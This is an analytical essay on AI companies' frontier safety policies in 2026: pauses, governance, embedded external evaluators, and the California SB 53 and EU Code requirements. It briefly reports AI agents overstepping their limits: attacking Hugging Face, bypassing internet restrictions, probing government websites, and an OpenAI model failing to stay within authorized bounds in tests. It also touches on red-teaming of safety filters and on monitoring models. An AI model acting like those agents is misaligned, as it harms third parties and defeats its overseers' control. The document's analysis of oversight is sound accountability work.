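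thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, and its standard is a "strong argument" that Anthropic itself evaluates, so he thinks readers ultimately have to trust the company. He still expects it to influence what Anthropic does. This seems mostly right, though "not a set of commitments" goes a little too far, because Appendix A does contain promises that Anthropic could break. It's just unlikely that anyone outside could show that their conditions had been met.

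He also reports an argument from Peter Wildeford about the industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic itself says are what it would take to keep catastrophic risks low. Wildeford thinks that if Anthropic doesn't at least match them while it is ahead, this will be a sign that voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Anthropic could answer that it promises to match them when it has a clear lead, but that promise covers only highly capable models.

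Tech Trenches accepts Kaplan's logic and finds it more worrying that the promise could disappear once it became a competitive disadvantage, without anyone having to lie or act in bad faith. The post also notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it removed it, but acknowledges that this doesn't show one caused the other.

Anthropic was right that an unconditional promise can be counterproductive in some situations. But it gave up more of the promise than those situations required, and before any of them had arisen.

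### The pauses of 2026

Companies did hold models back in 2026, which gives some evidence about how much their written promises mattered.

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that this probably cost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic had not designated Mythos as crossing the threshold for automated research, so Appendix A didn't require the delay. In thezvi's account, Amodei cited the delay when Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticized Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The delay is fair evidence of Anthropic's character, but Calvin's criticism was about what the company had bound itself to do.

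In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's framework requires a halt for "Critical" models, but the company didn't classify Astra as "Critical" until 1 September. The August pauses were therefore management's choice, probably with that classification in mind.

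Anthropic took similar steps that month. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which models train) for several weeks. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and no rule that an incident must stop training, so these steps were also voluntary.

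The second OpenAI pause is harder to classify. In late September, the company suspended other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the decision to the agent that had reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

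By then OpenAI had classified Astra as "Critical". Read literally, the framework's rule on halting development already applied to it before the September incident. The policy partly required the pause, but an incident seems to have prompted it. The pause also covered activities, such as tool use, that a halt to development wouldn't necessarily include.

Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described OpenAI's decision to cancel the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. OpenAI's framework would have forbidden the release if the company had concluded that its safeguards were insufficient. However, the reported reason was the model's behaviour in tests, and the framework doesn't set a failure rate at which a model becomes unfit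 for release, so management probably had real discretion. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, several weeks after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

In the autumn, Anthropic announced another delay, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks proactive and denied that any incident had caused it. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

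The blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The blog also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing is decent evidence that a delay occurred, but not that it was long enough.

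Most of these steps went further than the published policies clearly required, which counts against the view that companies will never slow down unless forced to. Anthropic also remained a leading developer after holding back Mythos, which counts against the fourth premise of its argument, at least for short pauses. But management can end a voluntary pause at any time, and all of these pauses were short compared with the time it might take to solve a hard safety problem.

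### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

On the eve of Anthropic's listing on 19 November, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The original source appears to be the amended prospectus of 10 November, in which Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research.

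According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in an earlier amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the new version, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. One day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's is about a single model and the filing's is about the company's overall pace.

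Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for five things:

- ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- an "eyes on everything" system, which logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from Anthropic's own staff and models;
- systematic assessments of its models' alignment, including study of their internal workings;
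- internal testing that finds ways around its safeguards better than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined;
- Risk Reports on the progress and findings of all this work, with review by at least one outside party.

None of these requires Anthropic to stop or slow down. Only Appendix A could require that, and neither of its promises to delay seems to apply. One applies only if Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic might meet the first condition, but OpenAI is too close for it to meet the second. The other promise requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show its risk is contained, which would be difficult to claim after the year OpenAI has had.

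In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. A few days earlier, co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised to publish a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The pretraining delay can't have been a response to the determination, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay two weeks earlier.

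The closest thing to a response was a rule Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. If a new model arrived every four months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 11%, and by less if researchers did other useful work in the meantime. In the same essay, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might extend its own over time.

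The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, objected to the direction of Anthropic's work more than to any detail of the policy. Techkoll describes the institute's 18 November statement as condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself and calling for limits on the company's political influence. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of publicly warning about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage. Mint attributes a statement from the same day, with some of the same signatories, to the Center for AI Safety. That statement accused Anthropic of retreating from earlier commitments.

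Tegmark's charge about private conversations is hard to check, but the "virtuous cycle" in Anthropic's filing is public and supports part of his charge. Anthropic can reply that it also disclosed the danger, and that it declared the threshold met when it could have waited for more evidence. thezvi had expected AI companies to modify or ignore a threshold if crossing it seemed harmless, and Anthropic didn't do so here. It deserves some credit for this, but the admission was also fairly easy to make because the policy no longer required it to stop.

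## Who decides, who checks and what is published

The pauses of 2026 depended mostly on the judgement of a few executives. A frontier safety policy should therefore specify who makes such decisions, who can overrule them, and how much outsiders can see.

### One release decision at two companies

Suppose a company wants to release a model in two weeks. The model may be able to help novices make a biological weapon, the test results are ambiguous, and the safeguards are good but imperfect.

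Anthropic doesn't issue a Risk Report with each model, so it may release a model before the next report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approves relevant deployment decisions. Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, unless marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, in which case both bodies must approve the report.

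At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It assesses the residual risk and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

| Who | Power over the launch | Interest in the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experts and internal critics | Can object | Work for the company |
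| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | The chief executive answers to shareholders; the officer is an employee |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | The board answers to shareholders; the Trust is separate from management |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Its members are company leaders |
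| OpenAI's leadership | Decides | Answers for the company's growth |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees | Belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, outside day-to-day management |

So at both companies the people who make the decision are also under the most pressure to launch. Microsoft's frontier policy of February 2026 likewise leaves the decision to executives or their delegates. This is partly unavoidable, because someone with authority over the product has to decide. Executives would also be blamed for a disaster. But a delay hurts the company immediately, while a catastrophe is unlikely in any given launch and would mostly harm other people.

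Anthropic's arrangement seems to give the Responsible Scaling Officer a veto, because both the officer and the chief executive have to approve the report. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, and it may be hard for an employee to refuse the chief executive. Anthropic bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company but doesn't require the same of the two people who decide. In his commentary, thezvi counts the policy's veto points among the soft commitments that seem to matter most.

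The board and the Trust have a veto only when marginal risk plays a "major role", and the policy doesn't specify who makes that judgement. In practice, the two executives whose power the rule limits probably make it. A better rule would require the Trust's approval whenever tests could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI could give its board committee the same power.

### When Anthropic needs an outside review

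Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research and, in its public version, leaves out too much for readers to meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that the public version leaves out too much, so executives can't avoid a review simply by disagreeing. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report.

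It is unclear whether the first condition now holds, since Anthropic's November declaration was about expected progress, not any particular model.

Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewers and needs the Trust's approval. Reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they should have reasons to be candid, so their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. The reviewing organization, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic.

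These rules are strict, but the review comes late. After its executives decide, Anthropic submits the report to the board and the Trust. It sends reviewers the report within a week of that submission and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so an objection could appear more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to work toward finishing the review before the board and the Trust conduct theirs. Until then, a critical review can embarrass the company and improve its next decision, but it usually can't prevent a mistake in the decision under review.

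Reviewers see almost everything, since Anthropic may redact their copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. But Anthropic can give different sections to different reviewers, so perhaps nobody outside the company will check the argument as a whole. Reviewers can't publish confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

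Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report and that Anthropic published it on time, even if the report's central argument was wrong. Reviewers can also assess the argument itself, as METR did when it found part of the February report inadequately supported. Both kinds of review are useful, but passing only the procedural one falls far short of showing that a company's models are safe.

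OpenAI promises less outside review. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it "may" obtain input from outside experts, and the company itself assesses each year whether the framework is adequate.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Outside testers have usually examined a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss both dangers that arise during internal use and weaknesses in the company's monitoring and procedures. It points out that tests of a final model could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face.

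An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access closer to an employee's. Amodei proposed this in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed it.

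*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said a month earlier that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the sources' description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

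Anthropic's position had softened by 15 October, when it announced its arrangement with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The main terms of three of these arrangements appear in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

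| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected alignment tests |
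| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's arrangement is closer than OpenAI's to what the two chief executives promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

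OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. His conclusion is right so far, though Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

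The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of Transluce's terms. If Transluce found a serious problem in an internal-only model, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack, the finding would go to the board's Safety and Security Committee but not to the public.

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it can keep an employee's account unpublished when there is no other evidence, which is when the account is most valuable. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something. All three groups can explain publicly how restrictions affected their work.

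Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and not all evaluators get the same terms as METR. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.

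Financial ties also threaten evaluators' independence. OpenAI gives Transluce computing power, equipment and workspace for its pilot, but no other payment. Anthropic, however, will pay the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but their partnership still gives it a reason to please Anthropic.

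Goodfire's role looks more like consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may make the models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as independent oversight.

Anthropic compares its program to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The most important difference, which the comparison omits, is that a bank can't choose its inspectors or end their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions, and none of these arrangements appears to let an evaluator stop a launch. The results so far come mostly from METR's work at Anthropic, which produced the November findings on automated research, and OpenAI's pilots have barely started.

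### Employees who report breaches

Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken its policy. Anthropic promises to let them report possible breaches anonymously, to more than one recipient, and to protect them from retaliation. At least one recipient is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a complaint about that officer can go to a board member. The company must investigate promptly and update the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. If it confirms a breach with a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. The policy should require public disclosure too, except for details that would help an attacker.

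A non-disparagement agreement bars someone from criticizing a company, often in return for severance pay. Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause exists. The promise doesn't release them from confidentiality, so a former employee could say that Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate and still be unable to publish the evidence.

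In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But embedded evaluation depends on employees talking freely, so a company should give them written rules on what they may tell an evaluator and promise not to punish anyone who follows them.

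### What a company should publish

A company can't publish everything. Details of how a filter fails could help someone get around it, and details of security could help a thief. But companies also withhold information for commercial reasons, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples. A reader should be more willing to accept the first kind of secrecy than the second, so it is important to know which kind a company is using. With that in mind, a company should publish at least the following:

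- **The policy and a dated change log.** Anthropic publishes a new version by the day it takes effect. OpenAI allows itself 30 days after a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework to publish the changes and its reasons, so it could release a model under rules that nobody outside has seen. A log should also identify each promise that the company has dropped. Anthropic's log explains five modest changes from July 2026 in detail, but for the rewrite of February 2026 it has two sentences and a link.
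- **Test results.** These should include how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. OpenAI publishes results when it launches a model, and for models under EU law it decides at least every six months whether its report needs updating.
- **Redactions with reasons.** Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. It aims to add a brief justification, though it warns that many will be very general.
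- **Incidents and departures from the policy.** Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what it had described, even temporarily. OpenAI analyses incidents to see whether it has to report them to the authorities, which is a lower standard than telling the public.

The best solution for sensitive material is to let a trusted outsider read it and report whether it changes the conclusion. Anthropic's external reviewers, for example, must judge whether the company's redactions are reasonable and whether any of them matter to the reviewers' disagreements with the company. The public still has to trust the reviewer, but that is easier than trusting a company to judge its own redactions.

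As a second check, Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading. In July it reduced the group guaranteed access to the full report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because some information was too sensitive to share so widely. This is a reasonable security measure, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a misleading redaction.

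### Anthropic's Roadmap and who grades it

Anthropic also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets goals with deadlines for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company describes the goals as targets that it will grade openly, not as hard commitments, and says it hopes other developers will publish their own roadmaps. The public version is redacted, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid revealing too much about the company's current protections to attackers.

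The clearest success is a goal on red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal, by 1 January 2027, of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company completed the work on 6 October. Its automated system attacked three generations of filters with the same eight questions that bounty participants had faced. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of filter and question and matched it in the other, taking 24 to 48 hours instead of weeks or months.

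This is an impressive result, but an outside grader might have had questions. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the reported comparison involved only filters for biological weapons. The 24 combinations reuse eight questions, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 separate tests. Beating the best human attempt on each question is also not quite the same as matching everything hundreds of people could find together, since they might discover many different weaknesses. Anthropic judged its findings "more substantial in aggregate", which was the standard it had set, and plans to publish more details.

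Anthropic's other grades show more clearly why it matters who does the grading. One security goal included a small simulation of work under extreme security, with equally strict physical controls. Anthropic moved the first phase's deadline from May to September, did not focus on the physical controls, and marked the goal as completed because it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts.

Another goal, due on 1 October, concerned whether Claude's training and behaviour match its published constitution. Anthropic retired this goal on 19 October. It had done much of the work, but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may be a good reason to stop the check, but Anthropic still partly missed the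 goal, and the word "retired" does not make that clear.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these explanations, since nobody could criticize the grades without them. The easiest improvement would be for the outside firm that checks Anthropic's procedures each year to grade the Roadmap as well, using the original wording of each goal. The next deadline is 15 December, for a policy proposal on embedded evaluators that readers will at least be able to judge for themselves.

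## What the law requires these policies to say

Anthropic can grade its Roadmap generously because only its reputation depends on the grades. Until recently, a developer that broke its frontier safety policy also risked only its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can owe California up to $1 million per violation. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of the most advanced models.

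Both sets of rules grew out of the voluntary policies. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the California legislature's finding that major developers had already made these frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. SB 53 therefore made the practice compulsory for the largest companies.

In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) explains how they can do so and calls for each signatory to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", which is a frontier safety policy under another name.

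Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it has to show its compliance another way.

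### The requirements in California and the EU

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models |
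| Risks | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; any other systemic risk the company identifies |
| Contents | How the company approaches ten subjects | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts of when models will reach new tiers, and who is responsible |
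| Publication | The framework, plus a transparency report with each new model | Summaries of the framework and of each model's report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk; the full versions go to the EU's AI Office |
| Updates | Review at least once a year; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Assess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if something such as a serious incident undermines it; send updates to the AI Office within five business days |
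| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | None in the Code itself; under the AI Act, up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

The ten subjects in SB 53 are:

1. national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. mitigations based on the results of those assessments;
4. review of the assessments and mitigations before the company releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
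5. use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updates to the framework;
7. security of unreleased model weights;
8. response to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance;
10. risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight.

The Code is more specific on several of these. For example, a company must name the attackers its security should stop, including "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues define these as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Security testers could work with a definition like this, but most companies' policies don't include one.

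The public sees less under the Code, though. A company can remove sensitive commercial information from its summary, and it doesn't have to publish one if that isn't needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's law also allows redactions, but the company must describe and justify them as far as it can without defeating their purpose.

Other states are adding their own rules. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which would fill a gap in SB 53. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to third-party assessment but not to commission one, so the company's transparency report could truthfully state that no outsiders were involved.

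### How a company can comply by promising little

SB 53 requires a company to have a policy and follow it, but doesn't set a standard for how safe the company's models must be.

Suppose two companies are about to release equally capable models that no outsider has tested. Company A's framework says, "We consider third-party testing where appropriate." Company B's framework promises three weeks of outside testing before every release. If both release their models, B has violated SB 53 and A probably hasn't, although the public faces the same danger from both. B's lawyers might advise it to copy A's wording, which the law allows if B publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

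The law does prohibit Company A from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires A to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. Readers could therefore see how little A had promised. But publicity alone may not persuade A to promise more, and the law penalizes B for having been more ambitious.

The Code is harder to satisfy with vague promises. Company A would have to set measurable tiers, justify why they keep risk acceptable, and include a safety margin for mistakes such as weak testing. It would also have to use outside evaluators for its model or justify why it qualified for an exception. Above all, a signatory may "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable.

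This is closer to a duty to reach a level of safety, but the company still proposes the level, and neither law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. In Europe, however, a regulator receives the full argument and can challenge it. Even if a company signs the Code and follows it, that is not conclusive evidence that it complies with the AI Act.

### Incidents and enforcement

The two sets of rules also differ on incidents short of a disaster. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, most qualifying incidents involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm.

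The July attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED, but there is no sign that it physically hurt anyone. It might still qualify under a clause on models that subvert their developer's controls by deceiving it, but that clause requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one is hurt.

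The possible fines also differ. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% of turnover is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. For a large company, a restriction on sales in Europe could matter more than either fine.

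The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

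In California, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the office may not learn of a breach unless an employee reports it. SB 53 therefore protects employees who report violations to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

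### Why companies keep two documents

SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable, but the company decides which document to call its framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the compliance framework as the first such plan from a major AI company. OpenAI now uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and as its public summary under the EU Code, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own policy.

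Both companies say the split lets their voluntary policies go beyond the law. OpenAI adds that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on legal limits for computing power. Anthropic says in its policy that it wants to focus on its most important measures rather than cover every legal obligation. When it introduced the compliance framework, it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of what best practice should be, even where that differs from regulation.

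#### Definitions of catastrophe

OpenAI's legal framework covers smaller disasters than its voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework. The legal framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, which matches the figures in SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves statutory definitions to the company's compliance documents.

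An AI-assisted cyberattack that killed 60 people would therefore count under OpenAI's legal framework but fall far below the threshold in its voluntary one. It probably wouldn't count under Anthropic's voluntary policy either. SB 53 would still apply if the attack seriously injured 60 people and killed no one. OpenAI's legal framework should cover those injuries too, because it incorporates SB 53's definition by reference, although its own numerical description mentions only deaths.

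#### Internal deployment

The companies' legal compliance frameworks appear weaker on internal use than their voluntary policies. OpenAI's compliance framework applies to released models, and to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework covers any internal agent that substantially advances the frontier. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted by thezvi, says Anthropic's compliance framework "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Anthropic's voluntary policy requires public analysis of some internal models.

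Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months. But these summaries are exempt from public records requests. Companies must publish transparency reports only when they make a model available to others, so a dangerous research model used only inside the company might not appear in any of them.

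#### Whether the enforceable document is the weaker one

Calvin called Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative to its voluntary policy, and thezvi objected that Anthropic has shown it will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real". Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

The criticism is only partly right about what the documents cover, because the legal documents can be broader than the voluntary ones. Anthropic's compliance framework has tiers for cyberattacks, for which its voluntary policy has no threshold. OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation and sets a lower limit for severe harm.

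The criticism is stronger when it comes to consequences. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a rule on halting the development of "Critical" models. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equally explicit rule. It says only that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk is too high, and that it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. If OpenAI broke the halt rule, it could argue that it hadn't broken the framework California enforces.

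There is a reasonable case for allowing this. If companies could be penalized over any sentence in a voluntary policy, their lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and the public might get one weak document instead of a weak one and a strong one. Companies also need to be able to try a safeguard before promising to use it forever.

But a company can meet the legal requirements and still publish more ambitious goals. METR (2025) wrote an example framework that combines material from the EU Code, SB 53 and best practices, and marks where each part comes from. A company could do the same and label its experimental goals as goals. Or it could keep two documents and state which promises in the voluntary one are part of its legal framework. The need for flexibility is a good reason to leave some promises out of the enforceable document, but not the most important ones.

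Moving a promise into the voluntary document may not remove all legal risk. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. It also defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing such risk, so an Attorney General could argue that a voluntary policy counts as a framework. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

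Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 ensured companies couldn't quietly abandon their transparency practices, which is true of the practices the law requires. Two months later, Anthropic narrowed a promise to pause that was in its voluntary policy. It announced the change openly, but the promise had not been clearly enforceable because Anthropic had designated a separate framework for SB 53.

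### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An allegation against OpenAI shows why the exact wording of these documents matters. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026) describes both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

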